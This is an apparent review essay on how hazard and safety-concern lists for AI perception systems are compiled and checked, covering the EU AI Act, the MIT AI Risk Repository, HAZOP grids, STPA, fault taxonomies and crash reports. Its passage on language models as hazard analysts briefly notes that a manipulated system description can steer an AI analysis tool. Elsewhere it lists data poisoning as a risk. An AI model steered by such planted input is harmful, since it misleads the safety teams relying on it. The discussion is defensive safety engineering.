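- six statements about the European Commission, the bodies that assess conformity or the Act itself
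- seven introductory sentences that impose no duty of their own

Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted the remaining 87 requirements into three categories: those tied to an AI-specific risk, those that demand a process and those that demand documentation. The raters also stated how confident they were. For each requirement, the team calculated a score for every category c:

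σ_c = Σ_j w_j · r_c,j

Here r_c,j is 1 if rater j chose category c and 0 otherwise, and w_j is 0.33, 0.66 or 1.00 for low, medium or high confidence. Each requirement went to the category with the highest score, so one high-confidence rater (1.00) could outvote three low-confidence raters who agreed on another category (0.99 in total). The vote assigned 27 requirements to AI-specific risk, 40 to process and 20 to documentation.

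Each rater also wrote a short label for the risk behind every requirement they marked as AI-specific. For a requirement that training data be representative and as complete as possible, one label was "Incomplete data". The team kept these labels even when the requirement was voted not AI-specific, a sensible precaution against losing entries. For example, the risk source "insufficient traceability" comes from an article in which no requirement was voted AI-specific.

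Forty-four requirements produced 107 labels. Two researchers independently merged labels with the same meaning and dropped any that they could not trace directly to the legal text. After they discussed and settled their differences, 40 risk sources remained. Of these, 17 concern data, 13 concern the interaction between people and AI, and 10 concern technical weaknesses and attacks.

The count of 40 entries depends partly on how the law divides the subject. "Vulnerability against cybersecurity-related attacks" is one entry, and data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial input are three others, although all three are kinds of attack. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the hierarchy for future work.

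### Why a repeatable procedure can still leave gaps

Anyone who applies the same rules to the same articles should arrive at the same 87 requirements. Later steps depend more on judgement. The team used Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters. It was 0.73 for documentation, 0.66 for process and 0.61 for AI-specific risk, the category from which the list comes. The minimum for "substantial" agreement was 0.61. For one pair of raters, agreement on AI-specific risk was only 0.46.

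Even these figures may be slightly too high. The raters had practised on 21 of the 87 requirements, discussing their differences and revising the instructions until agreement reached 0.61. All four also worked at the same institution and had similar professional backgrounds. The paper warns that agreement in such a group shows consistency, not that the interpretation is correct; a lawyer might read some of the requirements differently.

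Repeating the procedure can reveal careless reading, but even perfect agreement between teams would not make the list complete. If legislators left a problem out of the articles, every team that follows the procedure correctly will leave it out too.

According to the study, the requirements do not explicitly address distribution shift, a gap that matters for perception. Both Bosch lists include it, and the 2023 Siemens list covers it under data drift and concept drift. The study also names emergent behaviour and model explainability as gaps, though explainability is less clear-cut because the study's own list includes AI output that "lacks interpretability".

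The 2026 list also contains entries with no equivalent among the 24 hazards, such as automation bias (people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output) and the lack of a way to stop the system. Both lists come from Siemens and have the same lead author. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team read.

The study describes its 40 risk sources as a "minimum set", and the Act supports that description. Article 9 separately requires providers to identify the known and foreseeable risks of their systems. Its 18 requirements all concern process, and none led to an entry on the list. A provider could therefore address all 40 risk sources and still fail to meet Article 9. The study also leaves out the Act's prohibited practices, its rules for general-purpose models and its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the beginning), which may contain further risk sources.

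### A review of reviews

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database that merges other authors' lists of AI risks. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 1,725 risks from 74 documents, most of them frameworks or taxonomies. It sorts the risks into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. The average framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains. The broadest covers 20, leaving out four that other documents cover.

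The MIT AI Risk Repository began in August 2024 with about 770 risk categories from 43 frameworks and reached its fourth version in December 2025, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). The typical framework's coverage of the repository's risk subdomains barely changed as the database grew. For the first version, MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy reported that frameworks covered 34% of the subdomains on average and 70% at most. After the database had grown to 65 frameworks, an updated preprint by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), *The AI Risk Repository*, again reported an average of eight subdomains per framework, with a maximum of 19.

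Low coverage is not always a fault. For instance, 13 of the 74 documents deal with large language models, and their authors may have had good reason to leave out other subjects. But the average shows that a reader who consults only one general framework will probably miss much of what others have published.

The 24 subdomains are also an imperfect measure of completeness, because the team built them from the same frameworks that it then assessed. A framework that covered all 24 would be complete only relative to that set of frameworks.

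They are also very broad. The team started from a classification of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues and changed it whenever risks did not fit. System failures were among the most common risks that did not fit, so the team added a domain for them. Most of what a perception engineer worries about, including brittleness and rare situations, falls into one subdomain of that domain, "lack of capability or robustness". A framework can be counted as covering this subdomain if it mentions just one of these problems, so a high score is weak evidence that the framework is useful for a pedestrian detector.

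### Where the repository loses entries

The MIT team documented its procedure unusually well. For the original search in April 2024, a record's title, abstract or keywords had to contain a term from each of three groups: "artificial intelligence" or a variant; "framework", "taxonomy" or "review"; and "risk", "harm" or "hazard". This search, later citation searches and expert suggestions together produced 17,288 records.

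Two reviewers used software that learned from their decisions and moved promising records to the top. They stopped when further relevant records seemed unlikely, which left 9,343 records unread. The team read 91 documents in full, and 43 met the criteria. Of these, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following references and citations, and nine from experts. Keywords alone would therefore have missed more than half of the 43.

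The reviewers also had four key papers that the search was supposed to find. Three appeared, but the software had ranked the fourth several thousand records further down, which the team attributed to a bug. After they switched to another ranking model, the paper appeared within the first two records. This check was useful, but it works only with papers that reviewers already know about.

Slattery and colleagues also excluded theses, book chapters, documents not in English, and lists limited to one sector or one kind of risk. These rules exclude Bakhshi Germi's thesis and any catalogue written only for automated driving, although the team recommends specialised lists for narrow fields. The team added two of the exclusion rules after registering the study plan, to keep only the most relevant documents.

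The team then copied each risk in the original authors' words. It could place 1,506 of the 1,725 risks (87%) in a subdomain. The rest lacked the necessary detail or did not meet the team's definition of a risk. One person classified each risk, consulting colleagues when necessary. The team acknowledges that having two people extract and classify every risk would have reduced errors. It has not yet tested whether outsiders would classify the risks the same way.

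Since the original search, the repository has grown through recommendations. The team accepted 22 of 44 recommended documents up to March 2025, but only nine of the next 78. This might mean that few eligible frameworks are left to find, or that people have begun to recommend less suitable ones. The nine documents added about 200 risk categories, but the number of subdomains stayed at 24. This is weak evidence of completeness when the subdomains are broad enough to cover almost any risk.

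### Unpublished concerns and unfamiliar words

Combining reviews cannot uncover a concern that nobody has published. Borg and colleagues wrote up the Swedish workshops, so a reviewer can now find the question about truck cameras. A company that discovers a similar problem in its own tests may never publish it. Even published concerns can take time to enter general lists. Risks from interactions between AI systems appear in only 7% of the frameworks in the MIT repository.

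Reviews also tend to draw on one another. Steimers and Schneider's review, *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, is the most cited source for the 24 Siemens hazards and is also among the frameworks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which has a summary page for it. The two collections may therefore share a concern because of one earlier paper. When a concern is missing from both, the second collection gives less reassurance than a separate investigation would.

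A keyword search for AI risks can miss published concerns that are described in other terms. The title of the 2020 Bosch paper contains "safety concerns" and "deep learning" but none of the MIT team's search terms, so such a search could easily miss the paper unless its abstract included some of those terms.

The opposite problem arises when authors use one term for different things. Slattery and colleagues note that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. "Safety concern" is ambiguous too. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* reserves the term, as the Bosch authors do not, for properties that rule out deployment because no argument or experiment can help assess what remains. Someone who merged the two lists by heading could treat a manageable weakness as a reason not to deploy a system, or the reverse.

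Reviewers can reduce these problems by following citations and asking specialists, as the MIT team did. Both methods work best where fields are already in contact. A reviewer is unlikely to find work from another field that describes the same failure in different terms if nobody working on AI cites it.

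## Lists generated with guidewords

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts start from a description of the system and ask how each part could depart from what its designers intended. In principle, this can uncover problems that no expert has encountered or described in a paper, whereas a literature review can collect only problems that somebody has written down.

Chemical engineers developed the guideword method for pipework. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 1974 article by Lawley. A team of specialists divides the plant into parts and lists the attributes of each, such as the flow and pressure in a pipe. The team then combines every attribute with short prompts called guidewords, such as "no" and "more", to describe possible deviations. A closed valve might cause "no flow", and a blockage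 further along might cause "more pressure". For each deviation that makes sense, the team records causes, consequences and countermeasures. The guidewords ensure that the team considers deviations such as "no flow", but the team still has to think of the causes.

### A grid for computer vision

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015), in *CV-HAZOP*, applied HAZOP to computer vision in general to work out what a test dataset should contain. Nobody can test every input, because there are about 10^739,811 possible greyscale images of even 640 by 480 pixels. They therefore set out to write an "exhaustive checklist" of visual hazards, their term for situations that are difficult for vision algorithms. They chose HAZOP over other standard methods because it works for systems about which little is known and because its guidewords help analysts come up with ideas.

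The team began with a model that treats vision as a flow of information. Light carries information from the scene to the camera, the camera turns it into digital data, and an algorithm extracts a result. Information can be lost at each stage, and anything that causes a loss counts as a hazard. They recorded each hazard at the place where the loss first occurs. For example, a lamp that is too bright belongs under light sources, even though the error appears only in the algorithm's output.

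The team then split the model into seven locations: light sources, the medium that light passes through, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They described these locations with 52 parameters. The parameters for the medium are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles.

For the fourth step, the team took the seven standard guidewords and added ten for space and time:

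| Type | Guidewords |
|---|---|
| Standard | No, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than |
| Space | Where else, spatial periodic, spatial aperiodic, close/remote, in front of/behind |
| Time | Early/late, before/after, faster/slower, temporal periodic, temporal aperiodic |

Combining 52 parameters with 17 guidewords gives a grid of 884 cells. (The total depends on counting pairs such as "close/remote" as one guideword. Counted separately, the 22 words would give 1,144 cells.)

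The last step was to interpret every cell, which took a year including meetings. At least three of the four authors covered each location, with contributions from outside specialists, several of them from Siemens. Contributors worked through the same cells in parallel, looking for at least one meaning for each combination, its consequences and any resulting hazard. They then compared and merged their results into 947 meaningful entries. The entries outnumber the cells because one cell can have several meanings. Some cells have none, since "close" and "remote", for instance, do not apply to the camera's electronics.

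### One cell from guideword to hazard

One cell combines groups of objects, their positions and the guideword "spatial periodic", which covers spatially regular effects. The team interpreted this combination as objects standing at regular intervals. The consequence is that similar objects form a regular pattern in the image, and the hazard is that the algorithm confuses one with another.

For a car with two cameras, the objects could be the posts of a railing. Stereo vision estimates distance by finding the same point in both images and measuring how far it shifts between them. If the algorithm matches a post in the left image with its neighbour in the right image, the calculated distance will be wrong. An engineer can turn the cell into a test by collecting images of railings, fences and rows of bollards.

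### Do the listed hazards cause errors?

Zendel and colleagues applied the checklist to stereo vision. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant and 552 not applicable. They could not assess the other 106 by looking at existing test data. They then searched three popular datasets for examples of the relevant hazards. Two were Middlebury datasets of indoor scenes, and the third was KITTI, which shows roads.

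| Dataset | Image pairs | Relevant hazards found | Share of the 289 | Error rate in hazard areas compared with whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% | 1.15 to 1.95 times |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% | 1.47 to 1.97 times |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% | 1.05 to 2.23 times |

Even KITTI contained only about a quarter of the relevant hazards. All three datasets lacked many effects that involve several light sources, the medium or the sensor.

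The last column gives the range across six stereo algorithms. The experts outlined the areas where hazards appeared, and the team counted the pixels whose calculated shift was wrong by more than two pixels. Every algorithm had a higher error rate in the hazard areas on every dataset. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the small size of the hazard areas does not by itself explain their higher rate.

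The KITTI results are less reliable because fewer than half of the pixels had a reference measurement. Reflections and very dark surfaces, which are hazards for cameras, had also disturbed the laser scanner that supplied the measurements. Zendel's doctoral thesis, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023), reprints a longer version of the study from 2017. A statistical test there confirmed the overall difference, although it was not significant for one of the six algorithms.

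This is good evidence that the listed hazards matter, but it doesn't show much about what the list leaves out. To find omissions, researchers would have to start with the largest errors and check whether an entry explains each one. A second 2017 paper in Zendel's thesis comes closer to this test. It sorted images by how badly the algorithms performed, and found that images with listed hazards were concentrated among the difficult ones. This time the algorithms included one based on a neural network. The paper also suggests that difficult images can themselves point to hazards, but its comparison still started from the checklist.

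### How 947 entries became 1,470

Later documents give larger totals. The project slides *Testing Robustness of Computer Vision Systems* (Murschitz, 2018) mention about 1,500 potential weaknesses. Zendel's thesis gives "over 1000" in its abstract and 1,470 in a later chapter. None of these documents explains the increase, but the list suggests that most of it comes from a different way of counting.

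A copy of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* annotated by a later user has rows numbered from 0 to 1,469, matching the total of 1,470. A meaning with several consequences takes up several rows, whereas in 2015 a single entry could include several meanings, consequences and hazards.

The position of a light source, for example, takes up 43 rows. Three contain only the word "MISSING", and the other 40 have just 20 different meanings among them. A lamp close to the camera takes up four rows: one for excessive light, one for light that fades across the scene, one for shadows that change direction, and one that only refers to another entry.

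The row numbers were also already in use when the team was still giving the lower total. One of the 2017 papers cites hazard number 1,090, while the other says the checklist has "more than 900" hazards. The team may also have added some entries, since it planned to keep updating the list and referred to an improved version in 2017, but nothing in these documents suggests that it found 500 new hazards.

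The list became shorter when the team adapted it to particular tasks. The 2015 selection for stereo vision had 289 entries. Another selection in 2017, for indoor and road scenes, had 117 after the team removed duplicates and extreme cases. For semantic segmentation, where an algorithm labels each pixel with what it shows, Murschitz's slides list only ten groups, such as blur, overexposure and problems with the windscreen. Anyone who quotes the checklist's size as a sign of completeness should therefore state the version and what was counted.

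### Mostly conditions in the scene or the camera

Six of the seven locations describe the scene or the camera. The rows follow the order of the locations, and row 1,090 is about the camera's optics, so at least 74% of the rows come before those on the algorithm. Most of these earlier rows describe what ISO 21448 calls triggering conditions, such as fog, glare or regularly spaced objects, though some rows on electronics describe ordinary faults. They help a team decide which images to collect, but a row about fog does not explain why a particular network fails in fog.

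The rows on the algorithm come closer to safety concerns. Combining one of the algorithm's parameters, "models", with the guideword "other than" produced an entry on training data with wrong labels. "Before" produced an entry on training that stops too early, so that the algorithm learns only some of the relevant situations. "After" produced one on training that continues during operation, when a recurring dangerous situation may come to count as normal.

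Real-time performance is also a parameter, so slow processing has its own rows in the grid, but it has no separate entry in the 2024 Bosch catalogue. In this case, a known problem was easier to find with the grid than with an expert list.

The grid is less helpful for deciding what to do about a learned algorithm. Its underlying model had to fit all vision software, including hand-written methods, and treats the algorithm as a single box. The row on wrong labels lists an inaccurate model and erroneous results as consequences, but does not show which label errors matter most or how many a project can tolerate.

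### Guidewords for what the system reports

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, apply guidewords to the output of perception, which is a model of the car's surroundings. The software that plans the car's movements has nothing else to check this model against, so even a planner that works correctly can act dangerously when the model is badly wrong.

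Molloy and McDermid reviewed the standard guidewords and settled on ten:

| Guideword | Meaning for perception |
|---|---|
| No | The system misses a relevant part of the scene |
| More | It reports several things that are not relevant |
| Less | It misses several relevant things |
| As well as | It reports something that is not there |
| Part of | It misses something that is there |
| Other than | It assigns the wrong class, such as a static object instead of a pedestrian |
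| Reverse | It gets a direction or sign wrong, such as towards instead of away |
| Early | It identifies an object sooner than necessary, perhaps causing a needless reaction |
| Late | It identifies an object too late for safe behaviour |
| Intermittent | An object appears in some images but not others, or its class keeps changing |

They illustrate several of these guidewords with real errors. A system for guiding aircraft on the ground detected joints in the concrete as well as the painted lines ("more"). A Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light ("other than"). They also acknowledge that some guidewords overlap, as "no" and "part of" clearly do, and that with experience the list might be reduced to false positives and false negatives.

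"Intermittent" is the most useful addition. Analysts could treat a flickering detection as a special case of "no", but might easily forget to. Molloy and McDermid added the word because of past malfunctions, including a fatal crash in which the software repeatedly reclassified a pedestrian. Flickering did not appear in the Bosch catalogue until two years later.

The case study is a partial analysis of a lane-keeping system. Analysts first describe a scenario, including the type of road, the expected behaviour and what would count as failure. They then apply the guidewords to the information the car needs, such as lane markings, the curve of the road and the distance to the vehicle in front. If the system recognises fewer lane markings than there are, the car may follow the wrong path, drifting across lanes on a motorway or into oncoming traffic on other roads.

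The column for causes is much less specific. For the lane markings, it lists a malfunctioning camera, incorrect interpretation of camera data, out-of-range values and conditions that hide the markings. "Incorrect interpretation of camera data" recurs throughout the tables and could describe almost any entry in a safety concern catalogue, from poor labels to brittleness. The method is therefore good at listing output insufficiencies but leaves most of their causes unidentified. Molloy and McDermid expect the analysis to lead to requirements for the training data or the loss function, but the published tables omit the column for requirements.

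Filling in so many similar cells by hand can also lead to mistakes. In the row for "less" curvature of the current lane, the description of the deviation repeats the text for "more". Molloy and McDermid also mention larger limitations. They examined each type of sensor separately, did not distinguish between driving modes such as starting from rest and holding a steady speed, and postponed analysing failures that affect several functions at once. They were applying the method to a small delivery robot in a university building to get early feedback.

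### Guidewords for how developers build the network

Qi and colleagues extend the analysis to the development process and the network itself. Their method, HILLS, has three levels. The system level covers users, hardware and data transmission. The life-cycle level covers steps such as collecting and labelling data and choosing hyperparameters (settings that developers fix before training). The inner level covers the network's layers or, in a large network, groups of layers.

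The adapted list keeps some standard guidewords but gives them new meanings. For example, "less" now refers to a smaller amount of data instead of, say, too little water. The list also adds five guidewords: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has changed).

The case study is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. These are some of the results:

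| Level | Part | Deviation | Possible result | Cause | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data from camera to classifier | No action | Erratic path | Temporary loss of sensor data | Acoustic guidance as a second source |
| Life cycle | Labelling | Wrong label | Low accuracy | People make labelling mistakes | Check the labels |
| Life cycle | Data collection | Attacked | Data poisoning | Contaminated input data | Check where the data came from |
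| Inner | Feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Wrong outputs | Wrong hyperparameters | Use explanation methods to locate the problem |

Unlike Molloy and McDermid's method, the life-cycle level produces entries that would fit into a safety concern catalogue with little change. The inner level is less convincing. The entry in which "wrong extraction" leads to "wrong outputs" applies to any network that fails, and another simply lists too few layers as the cause of imprecise extraction and more layers as the remedy. With a guideword as broad as "wrong", an analyst can fill a cell without learning anything new.

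The two methods cover different parts of the chain from cause to accident, so a team could sensibly use both. It would then have to work out which training problem leads to which error on the road. Qi and colleagues try to make similar links between their own levels by looking for deviations that share a guideword, such as "no localisation" and "no action", and asking whether one could cause the other. They admit that this works only if analysts use identical guidewords, and that choosing guidewords is fairly subjective. They also sketch a network of probabilities that links causes, threats and countermeasures, but the numbers are only illustrative.

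HILLS is meant to cover all potential hazards, but its stopping rule works against this goal. Analysts may skip the inner level once they have found and mitigated all hazards at the other levels, and they have no independent way to know they have found them all. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Molloy and McDermid compared their results with another team's list or with a separate set of failures, so the number of problems each method misses is unknown.

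### Starting from unsafe control actions

HAZOP is based on the assumption that problems arise from deviations from the intended design, so it can overlook a danger in the intended design itself. Suppose engineers design a detector to work up to 50 metres, but the car needs 80 metres to stop. The car could still hit an obstacle even if the detector meets its specification. Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that methods focused on failures do not explicitly assess whether the intended function is safe.

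Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is better suited to such cases because it is also meant to find accidents in which every component works as designed. As *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes it, analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and identify the hazards that could lead to them. They then model the system as a hierarchy of controllers, look for unsafe control actions and derive constraints to prevent them.

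*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six ways an action can go wrong: it can be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or stopped too early. These prompts are much like guidewords, but analysts apply them to commands instead of to light or data. For emergency braking, "absent" means that the car does not brake for a pedestrian. The analysts then look for scenarios that could lead to this, such as the network missing the pedestrian or the specified detection range being too short.

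A controller can also be a person. The same paper examines what could go wrong when data scientists modify a language model. A perception team could analyse the release of a retrained detector in the same way, considering what happens if somebody releases it too early or doesn't release it after the roads have changed.

STPA is not clearly better for every purpose. Molloy and McDermid consider it useful for whole vehicles but prefer a model of information flow for sensors. They have also found it limited where a driver and a car share control, although analysts can extend it to cover such cases. Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier to carry out and communicate. An STPA analysis can also be incomplete. If the control structure leaves out the person who approves new training data, nobody will examine that person's decisions.

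### Language models as analysts

Working through hundreds of combinations is slow and repetitive, so researchers have begun using language models for it. A model can easily fill every cell, but it is harder to tell whether it finds the hazards people find.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) tested a narrower skill, whether a model could identify which hazards could lead to which losses. The model was given lists of hazards and losses for five systems from the *STPA Handbook*, and its answers on 75 pairs were compared with the handbook's. The F1 score, which falls both when a model misses links and when it proposes wrong ones, was between 88% and 100% for four of the systems. It was 66.7% for the fifth, a radiation therapy system, where the model found every link in the handbook but only half of the links it proposed were in the handbook.

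The researchers think that some of the extra links are real links that the handbook's experts missed. If so, the handbook is an imperfect standard for judging the results. Any comparison with human analysts has the same problem, because when a model lists a hazard that the human team did not, someone has to decide whether the hazard is real. The disagreement between the hospital teams suggests there would be many such cases.

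This test gave the model the hazards in advance, so it cannot show how many the model would have found without help. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* comes closer to answering that question, because it used language models to search for unsafe control actions. The paper reports that the models were effective at exploring problems systematically with the checklist, but this judgement is based on one example, not on a numerical comparison with human analysts.

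*SAFARI* (2026) uses hazard analyses from the car industry as a more realistic reference. It tests whether models can formulate hazardous events and assess their risk, including the severity of harm and whether the driver could still control the car. Industrial records are a harder test than examples from a public handbook, which a model may have seen in training. However, *SAFARI* covers the hazard analysis required by ISO 26262, which concerns malfunctions, and not HAZOP or STPA. A good score would therefore not show that a model can find the conditions in which a network fails without malfunctioning.

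To divide the work between people and a model, a safety team would need to know which real hazards each finds that the other misses, more than the average score. A model that finds 80% of the known hazards is of little help if people would have found the same ones, but a model that finds fewer could still be valuable if people would have missed them.

Using a language model also adds new ways for the analysis to go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to the analysis tool itself and identifies hazards such as unlogged calls to the model, results that come from different model versions without anyone noticing, and a manipulated system description that steers the analysis. A team can reduce these risks by recording the model version, instructions and inputs for each run.

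Analysts may also rely on the model too much. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), on the limits of AI assistance in safety engineering, draws on research into automation bias. An analyst who receives a grid with all 884 cells filled in may look less carefully for further meanings than one who starts with an empty grid. It therefore seems safer for analysts to write down their own ideas before they see the model's.

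### Where a full grid can still have gaps

Analysts can fill every cell of a grid and still miss a hazard, because they choose the grid themselves and may leave a part out of the model. In HILLS, nobody could find labelling mistakes at the system level, because that level has no part for labelling. Qi and colleagues added the life-cycle level for this kind of reason.

The analysts may also have chosen too few parameters. Zendel's thesis warns that this will probably leave gaps in the analysis, while too many parameters create redundant work, but it offers no test for the right number. Guidewords can be missing as well. Both "intermittent" and "perturbed" came from the analysts' existing knowledge of failures and attacks, so the method still depends partly on the experience it is meant to supplement.

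A cell can have more meanings than the analysts think of. Zendel and colleagues reduced this risk by having several people interpret each location, but the merged list doesn't show who found which meanings. That information would have helped to estimate how many meanings they all missed. An empty cell is easier to notice than a missed meaning, and it may not matter. For example, the checklist has "MISSING" in the cell for the guideword "spatial periodic" and the position of a light source. A line of street lamps would belong there, but another entry, under the number of light sources, already covers regularly arranged lights.

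A filled grid is therefore complete only for its model, parameters and guidewords, and it covers only the interpretations the analysts considered. The list is still easier to update than one from a workshop, because engineers can see which assumptions a new design breaks. Molloy and McDermid give an example from aviation, where manufacturers keep lists of known hazards for standard functions. Many large aircraft have landing-gear wheels that swivel freely, but the Airbus A380 has wheels that the aircraft can steer. This creates a new hazard, landing with the wheels pointing the wrong way, which engineers can add without repeating the rest of the analysis.

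## Lists built from recorded failures, and what crashes showed to be missing

Besides using guidewords to imagine what could go wrong, analysts can study failures that have already happened. They collect bug reports, repairs or accident investigations and give each case a code, a short label for its cause. They then group similar codes and stop when new cases no longer add a group, a point that researchers call saturation. Each entry on the finished list is based on at least one real event, but the list can include only failures that somebody noticed, recorded and managed to explain.

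### Ninety-two faults in deep-learning software

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, applied this method to software that uses DNNs. They took 1,059 items from GitHub, where developers store code and discuss problems with it, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. At least two researchers labelled each item, and only 149 items described an identifiable fault specific to deep learning. After six rounds of labelling, the team interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners.

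| Step | Items | Relevant to deep learning | New groups | New types of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 29 | 5 | None yet | 5 |
| Round 2 | 110 | 16 | None yet | 11 |
| Round 3 | 134 | 14 | None yet | 5 |
| Round 4 | 126 | 20 | 19 | 10 |
| Round 5 | 345 | 46 | 3 | 21 |
| Round 6 | 315 | 48 | 0 | 13 |
| Interviews | 297 passages | 226 | 2 | 27 |

The team stopped labelling after the sixth round because that round added no new groups. It still produced 13 new types of fault from 48 relevant items, but the existing groups were broad enough to include them. The study therefore reached saturation in groups while the number of types was still rising.

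The interviews then added two groups, one on the training process and one on the quality of training data. Wrong labels, which both Bosch lists include, came up once on the websites and 12 times in the interviews. Too little training data never came up on the websites but came up 14 times in the interviews. Humbatova and colleagues find this unsurprising, because developers cannot usually solve training problems by posting a question or opening an issue. Even after one kind of source reaches saturation, another kind may therefore still reveal many new problems.

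The final taxonomy has 92 types of fault in five main categories: the model's structure, the format of its inputs, training, the use of graphics processors and the use of programming libraries. To check it, the team surveyed 21 other developers. For each of 13 of the 15 categories in the survey, at least half the developers had encountered such faults. Asked what was missing, participants gave seven examples, of which three were general programming errors, one described an effect instead of a cause, and three fitted existing types. These results are encouraging, although 13 of the 21 participants came from the researchers' own contacts.

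Recorded faults can correct lists of imagined ones. The artificial faults that other researchers had invented to test deep-learning software matched only six of the taxonomy's 92 types. The taxonomy, published in October 2019, also included badly chosen loss functions, which Willers and colleagues at Bosch left out of the nine concerns they published three months later. But none of the taxonomy's five main categories covers changes in the world after a system's release.

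Later papers, including *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), have used the 92 types as a reference list. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same taxonomy to 25 faults selected from an existing collection. Seven of them concern hyperparameters, and none concerns the quality of training data. The selection may explain the lack of data faults, but a collection of repaired programs would tend to underrepresent them anyway, for the same reason the two websites do.

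### Bugs in automated-driving software

Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, studied bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. They searched for accepted code changes whose tags or titles contained words such as "fix", "bug" or "error" and found 766 candidates. Two researchers independently examined each one, starting with published categories of causes and adding new ones when a case did not fit. They counted 499 bugs and sorted them into 13 root causes.

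The most common causes were incorrectly implemented algorithms (139 bugs) and incorrect configuration (136). Planning, which decides where the car should go, had 135 bugs, and perception had 83. Of the perception bugs, 55 were in object detection, 17 in combining data from several sources and 11 in tracking objects over time.

These figures are weak evidence about what networks fail to detect. Of the 83 perception bugs, 19 prevented the software from building or installing correctly, 20 made it crash, and only one involved incorrect processing of a detected obstacle. The root causes are coding mistakes, such as a missing check or a wrongly assigned variable. If the code is correct but the network fails to detect a pedestrian, developers may have no code to fix. They might instead collect more images and retrain the network, which a search for bug fixes could easily miss.

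It is also hard to tell which bugs were dangerous. Developers explicitly linked only five of the 499 to safety or security. Garcia and colleagues think many others were probably safety-critical, including those that affected speed or lane position, but they did not want to guess.

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study that classified 235 bugs in OpenPilot, another open-source system, and gave faults in the DNN model their own class. The largest class, however, concerned the interface with different makes of car (31%), followed by planning and control (26%). *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) sorts bugs in Apollo and Autoware by how developers repaired them. One common repair was to correct how data passes through the program. This classification is useful for testing software, but it helps even less in explaining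 why a network misjudges a scene.

### What crash reports leave out

Most public crash records do not show what the network did either, though they seem a more direct source. In the United States, a standing order requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the road-safety regulator, NHTSA. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later. The child had run out from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. NHTSA also noted the time of day, the people nearby, the generation of the software and the absence of a safety operator. These details describe the circumstances well, but anyone compiling a catalogue would also need to know when the car first detected the child and how it classified the child.

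California requires companies that test automated cars on public roads to report their mileage and their "disengagements", which occur when the technology fails or the test driver has to take over for safety. Critics cited in VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* say this definition lets companies withhold some information.

Recall reports identify the affected vehicles precisely. For example, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo lists 1,212 vehicles with software from before a release on 7 November 2024 and estimates that all of them have the defect. Waymo left the form's field for the cause empty in two 2026 recalls, one about flooded roads (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)) and one about freeway construction zones (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)).

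Incident databases usually summarise official documents and news stories, so they have the same gaps. People can use them to find cases and notice when a problem returns, but not to learn causes that nobody published.

These gaps exist partly because the forms mainly cover what happened on the road, and the sensor recordings, training data and model belong to the company. Even with all of these, engineers may be unable to explain why a network produced a particular output. The best records therefore come from the rare investigations in which a company shared its internal data.

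Counting crashes can also direct attention to the wrong problem. Before its fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, Uber's automated-driving division recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in about 18 months of testing. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. A list based on these cases would have mostly covered rear-end collisions, with nothing to suggest that the software might fail to recognise a pedestrian.

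### How to compare a list with a crash

An analyst can break a crash down into separate failures and check whether the catalogue lists the concern behind each one, covers it only under a broad entry, excludes it from its declared scope or lacks it altogether. Abrecht and colleagues define the scope of their fourteen concerns, which makes their list suitable for this purpose. They consider only perception networks without recurrence or feedback loops, and they assume that people use the system as intended.

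The weakness of this sorting is that a broad enough entry can cover any crash afterwards. "Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail" fits almost every perception failure. A stricter criterion is whether the entry would have prompted an engineer to write a specific test beforehand. The entry on brittleness mentions detections that come and go between video frames, so an engineer could play a video of one pedestrian and count how often the detection disappears or changes class. The entry on rare cases does not specify which cases to try, and Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can anticipate all of them.

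Hindsight can influence this judgement too, because anyone who makes it already knows about the crash. It would be fairer to give the entries to engineers who have never heard of the crash and see what tests they write.

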